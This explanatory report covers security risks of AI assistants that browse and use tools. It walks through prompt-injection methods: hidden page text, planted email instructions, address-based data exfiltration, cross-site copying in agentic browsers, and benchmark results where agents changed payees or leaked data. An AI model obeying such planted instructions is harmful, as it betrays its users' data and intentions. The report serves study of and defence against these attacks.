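# Security and privacy risks of language models that browse the web and use tools

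## How a browsing assistant works

A browsing assistant is a language model that can search the web, open pages and use other software to answer a question or carry out a task. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Examples of browsing assistants include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which is built into the Chrome browser. These assistants read pages and messages written by strangers while they have access to the user's data and can act with the user's permissions. Anyone who can get an assistant to read their text can therefore try to change what it does, extract private data or make it give a false answer. An assistant can also make mistakes without outside interference, for instance by answering a question as if a false assumption in it were true.

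### One request, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it do more, developers give it the name of each available tool, a short description of its purpose and the inputs it takes. The model can then write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives the tool's description and result, but not its code.

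Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the cheapest flight for a particular route and date and add it to their calendar. The developer has already written system instructions, which set out the assistant's job and rules, such as asking before buying anything. The software sends the model these instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Together they form the context, which is the only information the model has apart from its training.

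1. The model writes a call to the search tool, with the route and date as inputs. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context.
2. The model reads the context again, now longer, and writes a call to open one of the fare pages. The software fetches the page, converts it into a form the model can take in, and adds that too.
3. The model picks a fare and writes a call to the calendar tool with a title, a departure time and an arrival time. The software creates the entry, using access that the user granted earlier, and adds a confirmation.
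4. The model writes an ordinary answer with no tool call in it. The software shows this to the user and the loop stops.

So the model ran four times for one request, and each run took the whole record so far as its input. A sentence from the fare page was still in the context when the model wrote the calendar entry. If the model had first checked the calendar for clashes, the user's appointments would also have been in the context, alongside text from an unvetted travel site.

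OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, so more than one developer uses this design. In Anthropic's version, the tool result goes back to the model in a message with the user role, inside a block that marks it as a result. The label identifies the source of the text, but it does not guarantee that the model will treat the text only as information, because instructions and data reach the model as one sequence.

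Software can refuse a tool call or ask the user before executing it. Who controls this step depends on where the tool runs. The developer's own program executes every call to a tool the developer defines. For web search and page fetching, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and several searches may happen before the developer's program receives anything. That program usually gets a record of the calls afterward.

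### From search to logged-in sessions

A chatbot with search is the most limited kind of browsing assistant. It retrieves pages and writes an answer from them, but it has no accounts on websites and doesn't press buttons, so the harm from a bad page is mostly confined to the answer.

A browser agent clicks, types, scrolls and submits forms on web pages. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) classes the browsers Dia and Perplexity's Comet as native agentic browsers, because the agent is part of the browser, while a program such as Browser Use drives an ordinary browser from outside through automation software. Chrome and Microsoft's Edge are conventional browsers to which their makers are adding agents. Whose session the agent works in matters most for security. When a person logs in to a bank or a mail service, the site leaves a cookie, a small identifying file, which the browser sends with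 every later request. An agent in that browser sends the same cookie, so the site receives its clicks as the user's own.

An assistant with connected accounts can reach private data without opening a web page. Once the user links a mailbox, calendar or file store, the assistant can query it with a tool call whenever a task seems to require it.

Products increasingly combine all of these. OpenAI released a separate browser, Atlas, in October 2025. It stopped working on 9 August 2026, the date that OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* had given users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), dated 9 July, announced a single desktop application that holds the chatbot, an agent for longer tasks called ChatGPT Work, and the coding agent Codex. The application has a built-in browser, can use local files, and takes plugins for services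 such as Gmail, Outlook, Slack and Google Drive.

ChatGPT Work can also use a cloud browser, which runs on a remote machine. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists finding flights among its uses. ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job directly, so the flight request might involve the remote browser for the fares and a plugin for the calendar. OpenAI designed the system to ask for confirmation before an action that is hard to undo or that commits the user to something. At launch, the cloud browser could open only public pages and could not sign in to websites, but MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a later version that can. The user types the password into a form that passes it straight to the remote browser, so the model never receives it, and the session stays separate from the tabs and cookies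 on the user's own computer. This protects the password and the user's other sessions, but the agent still works inside the account the user has signed in to.

Google's Gemini in Chrome reached Android phones across the US in August 2026, with links to Google apps such as Calendar and Keep (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). Subscribers to the more expensive plans also got auto browse, which carries out multi-step tasks and asks for confirmation before certain sensitive ones. On 4 December, Google extended auto browse to its cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

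### What reaches the model from a page

A person sees a web page as an image on a screen, but the model may receive it in a quite different form, called the page view. The page view determines which hidden text the model receives. Four page views are common.

HTML, the page's source code, gives the fullest view of the page but is bulky. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, shows a single form field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML.

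The accessibility tree is a condensed description of a page that browsers maintain for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. It lists headings, links, buttons and text boxes with their labels. In Vardanyan's example, the weight field shrinks to two entries, each with a reference number. To fill in the field, the model writes a call to type text into element 39, and the harness, the code around the model, finds the element and types the text. The tree depends on the site's labelling, though, and Vardanyan found that even well-known form builders leave buttons without labels.

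A converter reduces the page to plain text or Markdown (plain text with light marks for headings and lists). The research agent in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses one that removes navigation bars, footers, scripts, links and images, then drops fragments of fewer than ten words, leaving short, readable text.

Some agents work from screenshots. The model receives an image of the rendered page and returns the coordinates to click. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) places the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in this group. These agents have trouble with small, crowded targets. Vardanyan watched Atlas spend minutes trying to pick a day in a calendar widget. Many systems therefore combine a screenshot with one of the text views.

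The best view depends on the model. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), the more capable commercial models completed more tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. As models improve, assistants may therefore use fuller views, which contain more text that human readers don't see.

There are many ways to hide such text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) catalogues text that is in the background colour, one pixel high, beyond the edge of the screen, or underneath another element, as well as style rules that stop an element from displaying. Some parts of a page never appear on screen, such as comments in the code, metadata, and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes similar tricks in PDF files, where white text remains in the file and a reader can select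 it.

A web page can hide a sentence from human readers by setting it in white letters on a white background. In the HTML view, the model receives the sentence and, if the styling is included, the colour rule that hides it. A plain-text converter keeps the words but drops the colour, so the sentence looks like part of the surrounding article. Khodayari and colleagues say this loss of cues is probably why the models in their trials followed planted text most often when pages were in plain text. *SynPlanResearch-R1* filters page content by element type and fragment length, so a white sentence of a dozen words in an ordinary paragraph would presumably pass. An accessibility tree normally omits elements that the page has set not to display, but it keeps the white sentence because screen readers ignore colour. Only a screenshot removes the sentence, though a model may still be able to read faint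 lettering that a person would overlook.

Attachments and shared files go through separate converters. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) examined ten open-source programs that extract text from Office documents for language models. It found 31 places in the file formats where at least one program's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them, the program passed on invisible content, such as hidden slides, speaker notes or hidden spreadsheet rows. In the other 12, it dropped visible content, such as footnotes and text boxes. A user who opens the document to check what the assistant read may therefore see different text.

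### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

An adversarial prompt is any input written to make a model err or misbehave. Prompt injection is the kind in which the model treats the input as an instruction. The name dates from 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison popularised it.

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, a company might set up a model to translate whatever customers submit, and a customer might submit an instruction to do something else. If the model follows it, the customer has overridden the company's instructions.

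In an indirect prompt injection, the model reads instructions in a page, message or tool result and follows them as if its user had given them. The user is the victim of the attack. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email in the inbox, apparently from a vendor, contains instructions in white text to forward messages with the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it moves private data to a place the attacker can read, which is called exfiltration. Researchers also call the planted text itself an injection, whether or not any model has followed it, and counts of injections on the web usually include all such texts.

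Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that it targets the model's own safeguards. A jailbreak gets a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse, for example by wrapping a request for weapon instructions in a story. Prompt injection exploits confusion over whose instructions the model should follow, and the action it asks for may be ordinary. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests could still forward an email to the wrong person, because forwarding email is a normal task for an assistant. An attacker can combine the two by planting text that uses a jailbreak's phrasing to make the model drop its rules before giving it a new task.

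### Hallucination and false sources

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This definition needs some care when an assistant reads sources, because a false statement can match the page exactly.

If a fare page lists 89 euros and the assistant reports 79, the model has introduced the error, which makes it a hallucination. Adding that the fare includes a suitcase would also be a hallucination if nothing the assistant had read mentioned luggage, even if the claim turned out to be true. If the page instead lists 79 euros as bait for a ticket that costs 140 at checkout, an assistant that reports 79 has read the page correctly but still misled its user. The fault lies with the source, or with the choice of source. Checking the answer against the page would catch the misread fare but not the bait price, which only evidence from elsewhere could expose.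 The bait may serve its author as well as a prompt injection would, but it isn't one because it contains no instruction.

### Attack success rate

Tests of these systems mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The definition of a case varies, which makes the rate harder to interpret. A case may be a single attempt or a scenario, meaning one task in one setting with one attacker's goal. The tester counts a scenario as a successful attack if any of several attempts succeeds.

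The same test log can yield very different success rates, depending on whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario. If a test runs ten scenarios with 100 attempts each, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 1%. The share of scenarios with at least one success is 10% if all ten successes fell in one scenario, and 100% if each scenario had one.

Under one assumption there is a simple link between the two. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let the attempts be independent. Each fails with probability $1-p$, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so the chance of at least one success is

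$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and about 63% after a hundred. If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance after a hundred attempts is still nearly 10%. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly with little effort.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger when a few scenarios are easy, the rest are nearly impossible, and $p$ is an average across all of them. In the imaginary log, it predicts 63%, but the actual figure is 10% when the successes cluster. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the target responds, so later attempts are better than earlier ones and the formula tends to understate the danger. Anthropic gives an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment but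 publishes the percentage of attacks that succeed. From that percentage alone, readers cannot tell how many environments had at least one successful attack.

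## Why browsing and tools add ways in and ways out

Much of the risk to a browsing assistant follows from its design, so an analyst can identify it before testing any attacks. Every source the assistant reads and every tool it can call adds to its attack surface, which is all the places where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it. Analyzing the design can show that an attack is possible and which permissions it needs, but only experiments can show how often it works.

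### Instructions and data in one context

Early discussions of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the indirect attack, in which someone with no access to the chat places text in documents the model retrieves. The model cannot reliably distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read, so the researchers compared processing a retrieved page to running a stranger's program.

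They tried this on chat applications they had built on OpenAI models, with mock tools for search, email and memory, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read the open page. The researchers put instructions in a hidden HTML comment, and the chatbot followed them. At that time Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak, but the same kind of text got through when it came from a page. The planted instructions usually stayed in force for the rest of the conversation. These were single demonstrations, without success rates, on models that are long out of date. They showed that the attack was possible, and current assistants still put the user's request and the page's text in one context.

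Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases with the same underlying problem. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. Suppose a shop's website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the name box. A visitor who types SQL there can change the query so that it returns, for example, every customer's record. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a value, so if a visitor types SQL, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name.

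David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that this fix doesn't work for language models. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the piece in December 2025. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model processes all its text the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), so any text in a prompt could act as an instruction. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV has a hidden line telling it to approve the candidate. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give the recruiter's words priority. Both measures make the hidden line less likely to work, but neither rules it out.

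A model trained to predict the next token can still learn to tell requests from documents. People read both with the same eyes and mostly keep them apart, and a well-trained model might do so nearly every time, but there is no guarantee that it will. A parameterised query works even on inputs that nobody has thought of yet, while a model's training has been shown to work only on inputs like those in training and testing, and an attacker can look for others. David C claims only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Software outside the model can still enforce a separation, for instance by withholding tools from a model that has read a stranger's text.

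He would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an email assistant from searching the inbox while it reads a stranger's message.

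### Ways in

A web page usually contains text from people other than its owner. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) lists comments, product reviews, forum posts and adverts among the places where an attacker can leave text on someone else's site. An attacker who buys an advert can also target it at a particular group, such as the customers of one bank. Agents that work from screenshots are also exposed to text inside images. Search increases the exposure because the assistant may open a page that its user never chose. Greshake and colleagues noted that attackers can use ordinary search engine optimisation to get their pages retrieved.

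An attacker can email a target directly, without waiting for the assistant to visit a web page. If the assistant automatically sorts or summarises incoming mail, it reads the attacker's text before the user has looked at the inbox. Shared documents work in much the same way. The initial text can also be short, since it may only tell the assistant to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere.

Tools add to the text that a model reads. Many assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard under which a program called an MCP server offers tools to the model. The server supplies the tools' descriptions and results. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a malicious server that hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model normally receives before it calls any tool. A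 legitimate server can also deliver an attacker's text. For example, a server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, returns bug reports that anyone on the internet may have filed. *AgentTrap* (2026), a benchmark, covers a related route, the third-party skill, which is a package of instructions and files that a user installs to teach an agent a task. It tests, among other effects, whether a skill rewrites the agent's configuration files so that later sessions start from the attacker's settings.

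Each new connection also makes the earlier ones more dangerous. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a hypothetical product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. Text planted in any of the five can lead the agent to data in all of them. This creates 25 combinations of entry point and data store, compared with five if each system had its own separate assistant.

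Stored memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it arrived. Greshake and colleagues gave a test assistant a simple notebook and showed it a page with instructions to save part of the attack there. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then read its note and was hijacked again, though the only effect the researchers had chosen was a pirate accent. Chu describes a slower version, in which a document from a routine web search alters an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later, where an investigator would find no hostile page.

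Some assistants accept a prompt as part of a link, so one click opens a chat with the text already filled in. An attack through such a link falls between direct and indirect injection, because the user submits words that someone else wrote. It also gets around any label that marks outside material as data, since the text arrives as the user's own message. Greshake and colleagues reported an earlier variant, in which a website adds an extra prompt to any text a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes both into ChatGPT.

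Browser extensions can give attackers a way in even when the page itself is harmless. An extension with permission to change pages can insert text into a page before the assistant reads it. An assistant that runs as an extension may also accept prompts from other code in the browser if its developer hasn't properly restricted access. Chu's survey lists a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension, known as ShadowPrompt, among the real incidents.

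### Ways out

Data can leave through any action whose content or destination the model helps to choose.

| Channel | How private data leaves | Who can then read it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested address | The assistant opens an address that contains the data | The site's owner, in the server's records |
| Loaded image or link preview | Software requests such an address in order to display something | The owner of the site that hosts it |
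| Search | The data becomes part of the query | The search service, and any site it contacts with the query |
| Form, comment or post | The agent types the data into a page | The site's owner, or the public |
| Message | The assistant sends or forwards the data | The recipient |
| Code | A program the assistant writes contacts a server, or a code submission contains the data | The server's owner, or anyone who can view the code |
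| Link in the answer | The user clicks an address that contains the data | The site's owner |

Forms and messages are obvious channels for leaking data, and a confirmation prompt can cover them. Images and link previews are less obvious. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) describes how an injection could make ChatGPT include an image from any server in its answer. The chat window requested the image to display it, and the image's address carried the data. Link previews can leak data even without a visible image in the answer. Slack and Discord fetch any address posted in a chat to show its title, and *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) relays a warning that a chatbot in such a channel could leak data just by posting a link. Because Slack's software would make the request that leaks the data, a log of the assistant's own tool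 calls would show only an ordinary chat message.

Browsing and tools add many channels. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* names several that the company monitors: page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, searches in its research agent, and unexpected connections from small applications that ChatGPT has built.

An agent can also reveal a private fact through the options it chooses. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a trade union's membership list for its user and later registers them for a community event. The event's website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, as well as a general option. If the agent picks the union, the site's owner learns of the membership from an ordinary click. Across six models, agents that had read a private fact picked the matching option in 61.1% of sessions, although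 the user had told them to disclose nothing and the general option would have worked. The page contained no planted instructions, so a filter for injections would not have detected the leak.

### A leak through an address

The leak through a requested address combines several of these parts. Suppose a user has connected an assistant to their private notes and asks it to summarise an online article written by an attacker, who also runs a website.

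1. The assistant opens the article. It contains a hidden passage directing the reader to look up a certain note and then open an address on the attacker's site, with the note's text added at the end.
2. The software adds the whole page to the context. The model treats the passage as part of its task and writes a tool call to search the notes.
3. The software runs the call, because the user has granted access to the notes. The note is now in the context too.
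4. The model writes another call, to open the attacker's address. After the name of the site comes a long string of characters, which is the note in encoded form.
5. The software requests that address. The attacker's server records the request, as web servers routinely do, and returns an empty page.
6. The model writes an accurate summary of the article, and the user notices nothing.

The attacker has the note by step 5, before the user has read the answer and regardless of what the server sends back. The user might have wanted calls of each kind, so a permission check would have allowed them all. A developer who classes page fetching as a read-only tool would overlook the leak, because every page request also sends text to the site, and here the model wrote that text.

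Restricting the assistant to well-known sites offers limited protection. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) says that many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so an address can begin at a trusted name and end at the attacker's server. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that users learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks the exact address. ChatGPT opens it automatically only if it already appears in an independent web index built without access to anyone's conversations. An address with a private note added to the end would fail because it would be new to the index. However, the check doesn't cover what a page contains, and *AgentTell* suggests another gap, since the choice between two public addresses can convey a fact that neither contains.

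### Acting inside the user's session

Browsers have kept websites apart for decades through the same-origin policy. A script on one page can read another page's data only if both pages have the same origin, meaning the same scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number, so code on a recipe site can't read the mailbox in the next tab. The policy doesn't stop a user from copying text out of the mailbox and pasting it into the recipe site, because that is the user's own decision.

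An agent can do that copying without the user deciding on it. It reads the mailbox with the user's access, keeps the contents in its context, and can type them into whatever page it visits next. No script crosses from one origin to the other, so the same-origin policy has nothing to block. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with imitation websites. The agent first did a task involving private data on one site, such as a bank, then an ordinary task on another, such as a discussion forum, which contained a planted request for the data. A run counted only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data into the second site.

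OpenAI's Atlas copied data between sites in 99 of 150 runs, ranging from 12 of 30 on pages resembling GitHub to 29 of 30 on pages resembling Google Forms. Perplexity's Comet also copied data with each of the three models the researchers tried. In tests of BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, no data moved when the researchers removed the planted text from the second site, which suggests that the text caused the copying. The exact rates matter less than the finding that a fully working same-origin policy did not prevent the transfer, since each pairing of sites had only three runs and Atlas has since been withdrawn.

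The agent can also act on one site because of something it read on another, without moving any data between them. In a scenario from *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a user asks for a summary of a progress report on a work site. According to a planted note, the work is blocked until the agent clears an access review, and a link leads to a consent page on a different service. The user is logged in there, so the service records the agent's click as the user's approval.

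How much access an agent inherits from the user depends on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser from agents that start a fresh browser on the same computer. The first kind gets the browser's open sessions, while the second has no cookies but can still reach local files. An agent in an isolated remote browser can't reach local files and has no sessions until the user logs in there. An agent in the user's own browser also inherits site permissions, so if the user once allowed a meeting site to use the camera, the agent can join a meeting with the camera on.

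### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

Under Willison's test, an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an attacker's text can then direct it to send the data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Applying the test requires no knowledge of the model, and removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. A single email tool can meet all three, since strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox is private and the tool can send. Willison has collected dozens of reports of such attacks and notes that vendors usually responded by blocking the route for sending data out. That fits the argument from design, because a vendor can block an image request with ordinary code but has no equally certain way to make the model ignore a sentence.

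Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Meta's version of the third condition is broader than Willison's, which covers only communication. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or some other reliable check.

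Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's details (A and B), so it must ask before it books anything and may not open web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant browses and fills in forms freely (A and C), but in a browser with no logged-in sessions. A coding agent works on internal systems (B and C) and reads only material from vetted authors. An agent may also switch pairs during a session. For instance, it can browse first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal data. It cannot regain that ability, because anything an attacker planted during the browsing is still in the context.

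### What can still go wrong with two conditions

An agent that can edit files but has no outward channel passes Willison's test, yet planted text could still tell it to delete those files. Meta's broader third property covers this case. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) stress in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a developer can filter out a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but filtering is too late once a deletion has happened.

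A falsified answer gets past both tests because the assistant needs only to read the attacker's text and reply to its user. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give wrong summaries of search results, and Meta says its rule doesn't protect against misinformation in the response. The answer may also contain a link with private data in it, and a user who clicks the link sends that data out even if the assistant can't.

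Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving*, tested how much a seller could gain from such an answer. The seller controlled only the text attached to its own product, and used it to instruct the assistant to favour the product, relate it to any information the assistant had about the user, and offer help with it afterward. The seller never learned anything about the user, and the product always met the user's basic requirements. In one of three simulated settings, the share of users who accepted the product rose from 9.5% to 86.9%. In the other two, it rose by 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. The users were also language models, so the figures don't show how people would respond, but the assistant did what the seller wanted without any new permission or transfer of data.

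An agent without access to private data can still act on strangers' instructions. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that combining untrusted input with the power to change state isn't safe, even without private data in reach. Meta's research assistant, for example, could harm third parties by sending abuse or false enquiries through the forms it fills in. It also still has the user's opening request, which may be sensitive but is exempt from Meta's limit on private information.

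Removing all untrusted input would stop prompt injection, but someone has to decide which input to trust. Meta suggests accepting email only from trustworthy senders. A filter based on the sender would have let in an email that Alhindi (2026) tested in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*. The email appeared to come from a real supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice and an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account on file.

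Alhindi's experiment also shows that the Rule of Two can hold for every agent and fail for the group. Five agents shared the work of an accounts office. One read supplier email and could do nothing else, while others could see private records and approve or make payments. Each kept the rule on its own, but they passed text to one another. Alhindi therefore applies the rule to the whole team. Let $R(U)$ be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and $R(P)$ the set that private data can reach in the same way. Let $C$ be the set of agents that can change state or send something out. The team breaks the rule if

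$$R(U) \cap R(P) \cap C \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if at least one agent belongs to all three sets. In the accounts team, four of the five did.

The planted note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 the agent changed the supplier's account. No payment went to the wrong account during the test, because the invoice had been approved with the old account on file, but later payments would have gone to the new one. All the agents used gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, and the test used only one malicious email, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems. The route from the inbox to the bank records was part of the design, and the team-wide check found it before any model ran.

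*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes strict controls on what an agent's code may do, makes a stronger claim for limits on permissions: any injection that causes real harm must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability that the agent was not given. The changed bank account fits neither description, because the coordinating agent had permission to edit the list of payees. Alhindi found the same problem in a standard set of simulated banking and chat tasks. When each agent was limited to the functions its task required, every attack that still succeeded used only those functions. About half used the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and replaced the intended account with the attacker's.

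## Experiments by outside researchers on hijacking browsing agents

Researchers measure how often agents follow instructions in a stranger's text by attacking them on imitation websites, where an agent can delete a project or empty a bank account without hurting anyone. The experiments below test models made by companies the researchers don't work for. Most of the researchers work at universities, but some work for companies with their own AI products.

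### The parts of an experiment

A hijacking experiment needs a task for the agent, a planted instruction, a sandbox (an isolated imitation of the websites and accounts involved) and an automatic check of whether the attacker succeeded. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a banking case in which a user wants a bill paid and an attacker wants as much money as possible sent to their own account. The bank is a small program with balances and a list of payments. The researchers put the attacker's instruction somewhere that a stranger could plausibly write and that the agent must read to do its job. When the agent stops, another program compares the bank's records from before and after the run. It checks separately whether the agent paid the bill and whether money reached the attacker, because an agent can do both.

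AgentDojo creates its cases by pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The banking setting, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which make 144 cases. The banking, office, chat and travel settings have 629 cases in total.

Some experiments use a language model instead of a program as the judge, since a program can't easily check every goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

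### InjecAgent, AgentDojo and WASP

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark of this kind, used ready-made tool results instead of working websites. It combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The researchers gave the model the tool result containing the instruction and looked at what it did next. If the attacker's goal was to steal data, they had GPT-4 invent the data that the model's first call would have returned, then checked whether the model sent it to the attacker. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the researchers put a standard phrase about ignoring earlier instructions before it.

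AgentDojo added an environment in which the agent chose its own tools and each call could change the stored emails, bookings or payments. Even without an attack, 2024 models solved less than 66% of the 97 user tasks. Attacks against the best-performing agents succeeded in less than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, since weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even after starting it.

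Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, moved the test to working websites in *WASP*. They used copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and of a forum like Reddit. They limited the attacker to what an ordinary account holder can do, such as filing an issue or posting a comment. The attacker's goals included deleting the user's project and adding a key that would let the attacker change its code. The full suite has 168 tasks, according to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026). A program checks the state of the site after each task to decide whether the attack worked.

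WASP also found that, depending on the model, agents began to follow the planted instruction in 16 to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence" because the agents often weren't capable enough to complete the attack. This protection disappears as agents improve.

### Why fixed attacks stopped separating strong models

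All three benchmarks used attack texts written by hand, and newer models learned to ignore most such texts. *ceLLMate* (2025) described WASP's fixed attacks as too weak to challenge defences.

A low score can also have causes unrelated to recognising an attack. One of WASP's user tasks is to leave a particular comment on an issue, which an agent can do without reading the issue's description, where the attack text is planted. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) therefore changed the task so that the right comment depended on the description. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of zero on AgentDojo under its default instructions, but the records showed that it often held off on payments because details were missing. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification. AgentDojo can partly check for such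 problems by running the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, which shows whether the agent can carry it out at all, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains.

Even a perfect test with fixed attack texts would only measure resistance to those texts, not to an attacker who adapts. Debenedetti and colleagues made this point in 2024 and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, but many later studies kept using the ones that came with it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an automatic attacker to AgentDojo to measure how much adapting helps. One detector stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

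### BrowseSafe-Adapt

BrowseSafe-Adapt, published in October 2026, measures the difference between fixed and revised attacks on seven models. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,024 tasks from a large collection of pages with planted instructions, most of which came from live websites. The paper also presents detectors that they trained. Some of the researchers work for Perplexity, which sells an AI browser, but none of the seven models is Perplexity's own.

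Each task goes through the following loop:

1. The sandbox loads the page with the planted instruction, along with the tools, files, messages and invented private data that the task needs. The agent then tries to do what the user asked.
2. A verifier compares the agent's answer and any changes in the sandbox with a definition of success that the researchers fixed in advance.
3. If the attack failed, the verifier lists the conditions it missed. A critic, which is itself a language model, reads the record of the run and works out why.
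4. A generator, another language model, uses this feedback to rewrite the instruction. It can change the wording, formatting or position on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The sandbox resets and the agent tries again.

The loop stops when an attack succeeds or after 64 attempts. To keep the attempts varied, the system groups them by strategy. It favours groups that have come close to the goal or that it has rarely tried, and it sometimes restarts from the original text.

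The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. The unrevised column counts only the first attempt, with the original text. The next two columns split the revised attacks by the attacker's goal, and the last covers all goals.

| Model | Unrevised | Revised, goal alters only the answer | Revised, goal changes something | Revised, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
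| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

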